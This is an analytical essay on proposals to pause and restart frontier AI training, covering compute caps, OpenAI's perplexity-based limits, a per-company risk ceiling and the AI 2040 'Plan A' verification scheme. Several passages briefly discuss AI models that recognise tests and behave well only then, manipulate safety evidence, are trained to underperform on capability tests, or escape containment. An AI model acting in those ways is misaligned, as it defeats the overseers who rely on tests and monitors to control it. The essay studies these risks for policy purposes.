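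The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power over AI. Negotiators could change the thresholds before signing, and the parties could do so afterwards. The paper proposes involving few parties in changes so that the agreement can respond quickly. That would help if researchers found that even 10^24 was too high, but it would also let two governments agree to raise the cap by any amount.

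The agreement is meant to last until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. That condition describes what developers would need to know, and somebody would still have to turn it into a test. The agreement also doesn't provide for raising the cap gradually. Companies have already done training runs a thousand times larger than the 10^24 FLOP cap, so returning to that scale would take many steps or a single very large one.

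### OpenAI's evolving limits

The proposal that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026 has two principles. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI argues that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This limit could rise as human capabilities grow and as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques increases. The second principle would require a developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. A developer could therefore meet every safety requirement and still have to stop at the first principle's limit.

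OpenAI wants all leading developers to share these standards, since careful ones would otherwise fall behind. It cites its own September pause as an example, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage when it could not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The standards should suit different technical approaches, leave little room for misuse by third parties and apply consistently, though OpenAI accepts that interpreting them will take judgement.

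The company wants the test for the first threshold to be about monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers now rely heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out while it works. Brockman expects this to become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has named only one concrete milestone, which is a replacement for this kind of monitoring.

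OpenAI wants to measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p) over all the tokens

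and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The table uses the scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki's essay of 22 November, and converts them on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
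|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model given open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't predict what they will be. If the first limit is supposed to come before that range, little room is left, because the gap from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the gap between the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

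A limit on perplexity catches much of the algorithmic progress that a compute cap misses, because a better training method lowers the perplexity a developer can reach with the same chips. Anthropic's 2023 policy used the same measure, expressed as cross-entropy loss, to track effective compute.

Pachocki acknowledges the score's drawbacks. Laboratories use different test data, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would become looser. The score also ignores improvements made after the first stage of training, including step-by-step reasoning. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because nearly all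 of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages. If the industry had agreed in 2023 to stop just past GPT-4's score, the limit would have barely held back the reasoning models of the next three years.

Outsiders also can't verify the scores, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch. But companies can compare scores if they cooperate. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with permission and with the same way of splitting text into tokens, and got 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief suggested that companies that split text differently could report the score per byte of text.

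The proposal leaves most of the practical details open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit would fall, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. Pachocki's essay had already left open what the milestone was, how anyone would measure it and who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity can't settle the first principle either, because it doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people. OpenAI leaves that to society. In 2023 OpenAI likewise wanted people around the world to decide the bounds of AI democratically, but it admitted that it didn't know how to design a mechanism for this, and the 2026 proposal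 doesn't supply one.

### A ceiling on risk

AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop, suggests regulating risk directly. Its August 2026 proposal, which also includes its capability cap, would have the US government appoint several outside assessors and give each the access of an employee inside every leading company. The assessors would each estimate the chance that a given company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The weighted average of their estimates for that company would have to stay below a legal limit, and each assessor's weight would be the same for every company.

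Companies could then choose how to stay under the limit. They might train more slowly, withdraw a model caught misbehaving, pay for closer monitoring, or switch to a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. All of these lower the estimate, but a compute cap rewards none of them. A company with a strong safety case could go faster. AI Futures Project also expects such a ceiling to slow companies most at high capability levels, where it thinks extra time is most valuable.

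Its example covers the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The goal is to cut that risk to about 40% without falling behind China. With three leading companies, the project arrives at a limit of roughly 1% per company per month.

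The arithmetic holds. If each company has a monthly risk p, independent of the others, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(companies × months)

If three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%. A monthly limit of 0.94% would bring the total to 40%. At full speed each company would run a risk of about 2.5% a month, so the 1% limit would cut its monthly risk by 60%.

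But the climb takes 18 months only at full speed, and a ceiling that works will lengthen it. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down by itself for about a year at most. If a year's slowdown stretched the climb to 30 months and three companies stayed at the limit throughout, the total risk would be 60%. Keeping the total to 40% would require a limit of about 0.57% a month. Adding a fourth company to the original 18-month climb would raise the total to 52%. These totals assume that the companies' risks are independent, which they may not be. If almost all the danger lay in one mistake that all three companies shared, the total over 18 months would fall towards 17%, the risk from a single company.

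A monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk unless somebody also limits the time and the number of companies. The project expects less risk early in the climb and would allow a higher monthly ceiling later. That changes how the risk is spread over time but still doesn't limit the total.

The project calls its own limit of 1% a month enormously high. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours. The project's limit works out to about one in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an outcome that would be far worse than a plane crash. The project based the limit on what the United States could achieve alone while competing with China, and would tighten it if China adopted similar rules. The limit is a guess at the best available trade-off, not a finding that 1% is safe.

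### Can anyone set a pass mark for alignment?

Unlike compute, which is easy to count, alignment has no unit of measurement. An examiner could try to measure it through monitorability, or how reliably a model's misbehavior can be detected. Engineers could secretly prompt a model to misbehave in a thousand ways and record how often the monitors notice, and the rule could require them to catch 99% of cases before the cap rises. Such a test would be easy to repeat and hard to dispute.

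It could also mislead badly. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, and if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic warns in version 3 of its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that assessors would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence. AI Futures Project is more hopeful about catching companies that train their models to do badly on tests of ability. It thinks fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks would expose this, and that automated auditors could search company records for such training.

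Anthropic's experience is evidence against fixed pass marks. Its 2023 policy relied on tests written in advance. In 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold, because the tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms. In 2026 it also dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid. A safety case is more flexible, but the difficult part becomes judging the argument instead of writing the test.

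The evidence for safety is also likely to weaken as models become more capable. A developer can show that today's model is safe partly by showing what it can't do. Once a model could carry out serious sabotage, the developer has to argue from what the model is inclined to do, which researchers understand much less well. Scher and colleagues fear that the hardest alignment problems will appear only at levels where people could no longer recover from a failure. In that case, meeting the safety conditions at one level would be poor evidence about the next.

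Raising the cap in small steps partly solves this problem, because an examiner who has studied one model can tell more about a model three times larger than about one a hundred times larger. This is the best reason to limit how fast the cap rises as well as setting safety conditions, and it holds even if the threshold for passing is crude.

### If nobody ever passes

A strict safety condition may turn a pause into a permanent ban that no one decided on, and the backlog would keep growing. Governments might also find it harder to defend a rule with no visible end.

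Supporters can reply that a ban is the right result in that case. If the best researchers can't show after ten years that the next model is safe, the reason for stopping still applies. OpenAI itself says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. This reply is sound if the test is fair, but not if the test demands a certainty that no engineering project could offer. A regulator can't always tell from a failed result whether the test was fair.

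David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part in the 2023 pause debate, thought a pause should consist of lasting international oversight of AI rather than a halt for a fixed number of months. Governments would monitor large training runs, restrict dangerous systems and review what may go ahead. Regulators could approve a biology model with little ability to write software while still refusing a general one. Development would not have to restart all at once, and refusing one system would not block the rest. The drawback is that this requires a permanent institution that many countries would have to trust.

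Another remedy is to let the judges change the test, provided they do so publicly. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company could resume training after a false alarm only once it had written a new test and published the amendment. Requiring an outside body to approve such amendments would allow an unfair test to be corrected without leaving the decision to the company that had failed it.

### Pressure on the assessors

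Companies will try to persuade assessors that their models are safe, and AI Futures Project concedes that it is hard to build an institution that can resist this. It worries that a weak one would crowd out simpler rules that are harder to game. Averaging the assessors' estimates gives limited protection, because persuading one assessor can be enough to bring a company down to the limit. Suppose three equally weighted assessors each put a company's risk at 1.5% a month, well over the 1% limit. If the company persuades one of them to report zero, the average drops to exactly 1.0%. The median would stay at 1.5% unless the company persuaded two.

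Experience would not soon show whether a lenient or a strict assessor was right, because a company with a true 3% monthly risk of disaster would have a 97% chance of getting through any given month without one. Aviation regulators can learn from thousands of small failures. AI assessors would need something similar, such as forecasts of lesser incidents that they could compare with what happened.

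Anthropic's rules show how outside reviewers can become more independent by degrees. Version 3 bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and asks for reviewers whose income doesn't depend on it. But the company picked the reviewers, who had no veto, and the chief executive and one other officer made the final decision in most cases. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to ask for a review, though the reviewers still can't stop a training run.

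Governments could also abuse a cap that depends on risk estimates. A risk estimate is a judgement, so a government that wanted to punish a company could pressure the assessors to raise the company's score, and nobody could prove bias. A compute limit applies equally to every leading company, and an exemption for a favourite would be fairly easy to spot. AI Futures Project accepts that its ceiling is more open to this kind of abuse than its other proposals.

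A common cap would remove much of the opportunity for abuse. Assessors would decide only whether the whole industry could take the next step, and a fixed limit on how fast the cap could rise would constrain them even if companies had captured them. But a careful company would have to wait alongside a careless one, so neither would gain anything by being safer than the other. AI Futures Project's main reason for assessing companies one by one was to give them an incentive to be safer, and a regulator can't do that without also giving someone the power to single a company out.

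## How would the AI 2040 plan restart training after a pause?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is probably the most detailed published design for pausing AI training and then restarting it under control. It is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story. In its *AI 2040* announcement, AI Futures Project stresses that the story shows what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. The happy ending is therefore not evidence that the plan would work, but the detailed steps help to show where it might fail.

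Training stops twice in the AI 2040 scenario. The first halt comes with a deal between the United States and China around 2029, and lasts while the two countries set up inspections and agree on rules. Training then resumes under a rising limit on capability. In the mid-2030s the two countries stop again, once AI matches top human experts in practically every profession, and spend years using that AI to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

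### From the deal to the restart

In the AI 2040 scenario, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president proposes joint regulation to China. *AI 2040* suggests China might accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States has to let China check that it is complying, and in the alternative storylines where the United States refuses, there is no deal. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, the first agreement is a crude, rushed stopgap that later develops into a more robust one.

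The two governments then locate the chips. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, so the governments order them to ship only to licensed customers and put auditors from both countries in the factories. They use the manufacturers' customer records to trace chips already sold. Alexander says the authors expect to find 98.5% of them this way. 80,000 Hours' interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The governments move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can enter.

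Ordinary devices are a much smaller worry because nobody could secretly enlist enough of them to train a frontier model. Plan A estimates that this would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

During the pause, companies can keep running their existing models while the deal constrains new training, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Customers keep their AI services and companies keep their revenue. But the same chips can serve customers or train a stronger model, so each country needs proof of how the other is using its chips.

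Negotiators use this time to write the lasting rules. Kokotajlo expects an ongoing process rather than a single treaty. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two governments' staffs were in constant contact even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. He imagines hundreds of officials on each side keeping in similar contact. Other countries eventually join in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

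In the story, the inspection equipment is in place in 2030. Alexander says the technology is one to two years from being ready, so if work on it began only when the deal was signed, the halt would have to last at least that long. If total AI computing capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a halt of one to two years would leave a backlog of 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude at restart. Building the equipment in advance would shorten the halt and reduce the backlog.

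Under the plan, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would do the training after the restart. They would work in monitored data centres under a ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same time and by the same amount. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could see what its regulator had allowed.

### Checking that chips only run existing models

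*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes how such checks could work between countries that don't trust each other. Taps on the network cables copy the data going into and out of the chips. Small, simple computers record a digital fingerprint of each piece of work, so the operator can't alter the record later. Only one side has to trust each of these computers. Inspectors then pick records at random and repeat the work on machines with no outside connection. If an approved model given the same input doesn't produce the recorded output, the chips were doing something else.

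Random sampling keeps the cost low. If a fraction f of the recorded work is forbidden, and inspectors repeat n pieces of it, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the work were forbidden, 300 checks would catch it 95% of the time, however large the data centre. At 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. This calculation covers only work that leaves a record. For the rest, the working-paper version adds physical monitoring, an account of how each chip's capacity was used, and memory wipes, which would destroy any partial results a chip was storing for a hidden training run.

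The plan relies on equipment that engineers haven't finished. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the field hopes to make it possible to prove that certain chips only run models and don't train them, and that researchers are developing the components and pilot systems. Amodo works on this technology, so its confidence that the checks are possible deserves somewhat less weight.

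The checks could also reduce people's privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, points out that the taps would give governments readable access to nearly everything people do with AI. Under the scenario, some computing would keep no customer data, but only the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, with partial protection for another 100 million. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share. He also argued that an unregulated race would be worse for privacy because fewer companies and countries would control the best systems. Even so, a government could keep the taps and drop the protections.

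### The rules after the restart

The plan's central rule forbids a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes too fast for anyone to follow. Progress continues at roughly the pace of the past couple of decades. To maintain that pace, the participating countries try to get most improvement from larger training runs and hold back better methods. They also decide that publicly released AI should be bad at AI research.

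The compute caps described earlier do nearly the opposite, since they limit only the size of training runs. Plan A favors growth in compute because methods are information and can leak to a secret project, whereas chips can't. A reply under *Additional research for Plan A* gives this as the reason to "deliberately scale compute".

Companies must also publish what happens in their training data centres, including the activity logs, the design of each model and the techniques for aligning it. The data centres that serve customers stay private. Publication lets outside researchers spot a dangerous technique while it is still an experiment. It also weakens the motive to race, since a company can't keep a discovery to itself for long.

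In the story's example, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from little data. Researchers around the world notice at once. Safety cases rely on studying a model before its release, so a model that keeps learning afterwards would undermine them. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators and outside assessors want a ban. The US president and Xi Jinping argue by phone, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

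Publication also supports the third rule, that several companies in several countries should reach similar capability. If one project is far ahead, it can make a large jump before anyone else can judge or match it. Kokotajlo expects the gap to close naturally once everyone can read how the leading models were trained and nobody is allowed to race ahead.

The fourth rule limits how fast the world can add computing power and robots. Buteau reports that governments auction permits for both and pay the proceeds to citizens. According to 80,000 Hours, countries use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. If compute doubles every year, it grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, compared with about 0.5 recently. A company that wants to expand faster has to buy permits from someone else, so the total stays the same. The payments to citizens give voters a reason to support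 the deal. In the story, they begin in 2033 at $25,000 a person and reach $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

The AI 2040 plan slows AI development and limits sudden jumps in capability, but society still has to adapt to more change than in any earlier period. The economy grows about 85% in a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

### Who decides when the ceiling rises?

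The 2031 dispute also shows the weakest part of the restart, which is how countries decide what to ban. They ban a training practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a procedure at all, because governments sign agreements to settle disputes by rules, but here the two leaders bargain and threaten each other until one gives way. The critic doubts this would produce a wise decision and thinks neither side would accept a system that let third countries outvote it.

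Kokotajlo's team debated how much structure to impose and decided to impose little. One author replied that openness would improve on the present situation even if countries had to handle each case as it came up, and invited better proposals.

If the two countries can't agree on raising the ceiling, it presumably stays where it is, which is safe. But companies can apparently use a new technique until the governments agree to ban it. Continual learning, for example, could let a model become more capable after it had passed under the ceiling, so its capabilities could jump while the governments argued over a ban. Suspending any disputed technique until both sides approved it would fix this, but would also give each side a veto over the other's research.

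### Costs and chances

AI 2040 estimates that verification would be cheap, with the first round of equipment costing less than $10 billion and each new data centre costing perhaps 0.1–1% more.

The AI 2040 project estimates that if China competently hid chips starting a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% confidence range) without the United States getting clear evidence. This assumes that the United States also enforces the deal competently. In a comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi's survey of responses, the project says such a secret effort would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal. The comment puts the chance that a secret effort reaches top-expert AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%.

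The deal itself is much more likely to fail. The same comment puts the chance that it dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the authors' figure as roughly 48% within ten years.

80,000 Hours reports a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, while Friedman says individual authors gave 3–15%. If about half of such deals would fail within ten years, the 5–20% range implies a 2.5–10% chance that a deal is signed and lasts ten years. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, but he recommends it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

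Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy while assuming the political change the policy depends on. That is a fair criticism of the story as an argument that governments would sign. It applies less to the technical parts, because who is president doesn't affect whether the sampling checks work or whether the estimate of hidden chips is accurate.

### Would publishing research speed everyone up?

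A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that publishing AI research would undo the slowdown. Most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their ideas openly, as Google did with its paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they keep sharing everything, someone may publish a method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware, and restrictions on giant data centres would then achieve little. The commenter proposed making it a serious crime to share advanced methods with people who lack a security clearance.

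The project replied that banning such discussion would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. It was open to stricter limits if there were political will and a way to reduce that harm. Another commenter asked what would happen once the American and Chinese governments both had an extremely efficient secret method. Each could use it without the other knowing, so secrecy might not keep the deal stable either. A third thought the worry was overstated because about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute, but gave no evidence for that figure.

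The scenario's own example supports the objection, since it describes continual learning as "a huge gift" to any secret project. The two leaders can ban the technique in licensed data centres, but by then the company's results are public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* also found that even strict compute caps would probably not dramatically slow the development of better methods, and Plan A lets compute grow. The plan therefore relies on weaker incentives and on regulators steering research, and neither has been tried at this scale. A middle course would be to show frontier research only to inspectors and accredited safety researchers from every member country. That would lose some public scrutiny, but the restriction could be loosened later, whereas publication could not be undone.

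### Does the build-up of chips recreate the backlog?

Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might accelerate, calls the growing stock of chips "dry tinder". Under Plan A, the world keeps adding compute that the rules bar from the most dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, companies could quickly switch that compute to the barred research.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that countries racing again after a breakdown might have one or even two orders of magnitude more compute than before the deal. If compute doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years and a hundredfold in nearly seven, so a deal that restarted training in 2030 would reach the upper figure before 2037. The scenario begins 2029 with computing power equal to about 200 million H100 chips, and its limits on data retention provide for as many as 100 billion, 500 times as much.

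If the deal breaks down, the plan calls for destroying the computers built since it was made, which would return both countries to roughly where they started. Whether they would do this depends on competition between states. Limiting the chips themselves would not depend on it. One person who worked on the project favours such a version, which he calls "Plan A*". Methods would keep improving, but heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would slow that progress, and he thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. *Additional research for Plan A* says this version would also be easier to enforce.

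Letting compute grow keeps lawful companies ahead of a hidden project, while limiting it leaves less compute for a race if the deal breaks down. The choice depends on which failure is more dangerous. AI 2040 estimates that the deal is about five times as likely to fail as a hidden project is to succeed. That favours limiting compute, though not conclusively, because the 10% estimate for a hidden project's success assumes Plan A as written. A hidden project would have a better chance if everyone else had fewer chips.

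### Would a complete shutdown be better?

The scenario calls its strictest alternative Plan S, for "shut it all down". Under this version, companies keep running existing models and building data centres to serve them, but nobody may train new ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is similar, and would ban much of the research that would be published under Plan A.

Some critics would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines that print circuits onto silicon, and split up the teams that know how to build them. Chips would then no longer pile up during the pause. If the agreement failed, countries would have to rebuild the industry before they could race, which would give others time to notice.

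One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little while the world had hundreds of millions, but it could matter a great deal if most of those were destroyed. The project could also gain one or two orders of magnitude from better methods while negotiators spent years arguing over how to restart.

Alexander's main argument against going too slowly is that agreements don't last. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. But he also says that New START and its predecessor held for decades, as long as Plan S would need. He adds that dangerous AI will become cheaper to train, and that other threats, such as engineered pandemics, will accumulate in the meantime.

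Supporters of the two plans also disagree about how to use the time. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking 100 times faster than people might do it in a few years. Plan A restarts training to develop these AI researchers. One supporter of a longer halt would instead use the time to raise human intelligence, which Kokotajlo thinks is very unlikely on a large scale within 30 years.

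The restart makes sense only if people can keep control of AI at the level of top experts. A commenter on Zvi's survey expected that millions of such systems would soon escape any political order, however closely people watched them. Plan A would keep them in sealed data centres, have AI from rival companies monitor them, and hire people to attack the defences. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. If they also failed to contain expert-level AI, developers following Plan A would have built the systems that Plan S forbids. The authors call Plan S a serious proposal and say it "might even be better than Plan A".

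## Does slowing training compute slow AI capability?

Slowing the growth of training compute only partly slows the growth of AI capability, because algorithms keep improving under a cap. Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are about threefold to sixfold a year.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much a complete freeze could slow growth in effective compute. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year (0.70 OOM). If methods also improve threefold a year (0.48 OOM), effective compute grows about fifteenfold (1.18 OOM), and freezing physical compute removes 59% of that growth in OOMs. If methods improve sixfold (0.78 OOM), the freeze removes only 47%. A freeze would have a larger effect if researchers needed ever more compute to find better methods, but the study of past innovations described earlier suggests that caps would not slow improvements in methods dramatically.

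### Correcting the cap for better methods

Measured in OOM, the growth of physical compute and the gain from better methods add up to the growth of effective compute. Let c be the yearly rise in the physical cap and a the yearly gain from algorithmic progress. In effective terms, the largest permitted run then grows by c + a each year. If planners want it to grow by no more than s, they need

c + a ≤ s, which means c ≤ s − a

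If a is larger than s, the right-hand side is negative and the cap has to fall.

| Permitted growth in effective compute (s) | Cap if methods improve 3x a year (a = 0.48) | Cap if methods improve 6x a year (a = 0.78) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls to a third each year | Falls to a sixth each year |
| 0.2 OOM a year (58%) | Falls 47% a year | Falls 74% a year |
| 0.5 OOM a year (about 3x) | Rises 5% a year | Falls 47% a year |
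| 1.0 OOM a year (10x) | Rises 3.3-fold a year | Rises 1.7-fold a year |

This is why the 0.2 OOMs/year target needs its efficiency rule. If regulators applied the target only to physical compute, effective compute could still grow nearly fivefold a year under the slower estimate of algorithmic progress and more than ninefold under the faster one.

The correction also conflicts with clearing the backlog. If feasible runs grow 0.5 OOM a year, a cap that catches up with them must rise faster than that. Effective compute could then grow by more than 0.98 OOM a year (roughly tenfold) with the slower estimate and more than 1.28 OOM (roughly nineteenfold) with the faster one. Planners can keep progress slow while shrinking the backlog only if growth in chips slows too.

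### A ceiling that moves down

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in Time magazine that the six-month pause proposed in the open letter was too little. He called for a cap on the compute anyone could use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient training methods. In the formula, this means s is zero and the cap falls at the rate a.

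A compute ceiling becomes harder to enforce as it falls. A ceiling that starts at 10^26 FLOP would be 4 × 10^23 after five years if methods improve threefold a year, and 1.3 × 10^22 if they improve sixfold. A modern AI chip does about 10^15 operations a second, so a hundred of them at full speed could finish a run at the lower of these limits in a day and a half. Inspectors who began by watching a handful of companies would have to watch anyone with a hundred chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ease this problem by restricting research into better methods, which lowers a.

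Regulators would also have to estimate a, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and any error would compound. If they assume threefold progress and the truth is sixfold, the effective limit doubles every year and is 32 times too high after five years. If they assume sixfold and the truth is threefold, it halves every year. They can only measure progress after the fact, by comparing how much compute developers need to reach an old score now and how much they needed before, and companies keep their best methods secret.

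The rate at which methods improve may be rising too. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, which doesn't separate better methods from more compute, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the whole doubling applied to methods, threefold annual progress would become ninefold, and *a* would be 0.95. To hold effective growth to 0.5 OOM a year, regulators would then have to cut the cap by 65% a year instead of raising it by 5%.

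### What a training cap misses

Developers can also make a model more useful without a larger training run. After training a model to predict text, they usually train it further on particular tasks, for instance by rewarding correct answers. A cap can count the compute used in this further training, as the 0.2 OOMs/year target does, but the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that the gains may be large relative to the compute.

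Companies can also use more compute to run the model, which a cap on training does not limit. Many models do better if they reason for longer, or if they make several attempts and choose the best. A company with more chips can run more copies at once as well. If AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, as Emberson estimates it has since 2022, then after two years a company could run about eleven times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work about eleven times as long on a question.

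Better software around a model also makes it more capable. Engineers can connect a model to a search engine, let it run programs and keep notes, or divide a large job among many copies. This takes little or no training compute, and both the developer and outsiders can do it. A safety test at release may therefore underestimate what people can do with the same model a year later.

Let u be the yearly gain from all of this, expressed as an equivalent growth in effective compute. The correction becomes

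c ≤ s − a − u

If a is 0.48, s is 0.5 and u is 0.2, the cap has to fall by about a third each year. But u is even harder to estimate than a, because extra reasoning and better tools help much more with some tasks than others.

Automated AI R&D is a larger problem for a cap because its effects compound. Models help find better methods, which go into stronger models, which do better research. By Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A training cap doesn't stop companies from using their existing models this way, which raises *a*.

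Several proposals therefore limit something other than the size of a training run.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

AI Futures Project suggests limiting the share of its compute that a company can spend on improving its models. In its example, a company must use at least 70% to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, or donate that 25% to safety non-profits. That leaves at most 5% for research into stronger models, including training them. Requiring a company to use 100% for customers would amount to a pause, because any chips without customers would have to stand idle.

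Auditors would check what the chips were doing instead of adding up the FLOP in each run. The project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, backed by legal protection and harsh penalties, might be enough to verify the customer share. It would prefer outside or government auditors with a privileged employee's access, who could confirm that the customers were real.

The main way to game the customer share would be to use sales for research. An outside firm could use a company's models to produce training data and send it back, or the company could train on records of how customers used its models. The project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, and auditors would check for both. Even with a customer share of 100%, companies could produce large amounts of training data before the rule took effect, and their staff could keep finding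 ways to run models more cheaply.

The safety share is harder to police because much research improves both safety and capability, and companies know far more about their own work than a regulator does. The project proposes that companies publish the research they do with this share, an idea it credits to alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A company that used the safety share for capability research would then pay for all the compute and give the results to all its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, without deciding what it was for.

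However, a company that must publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid leaking them, and research on outdated systems is less useful. The project would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm if they spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, with agreed exceptions for details such as a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, but auditors would make sure that any advance in capability was made public. If this worked, the share could rise to 25%. Alternatively, companies could keep the research private, with auditors confirming that it is about safety and estimating how much it would also improve the company's main models.

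The project has modelled the effect of the 70% and 25% minimums, assuming that they begin when AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The model assumes that the safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. Capability research then gets the equivalent of 10% of compute, the same as under a customer share of 90% with no safety share. The model projects slower progress to the most advanced AI, but most of the extra time comes at relatively low capability levels, and the project thinks time is most valuable near the highest levels.

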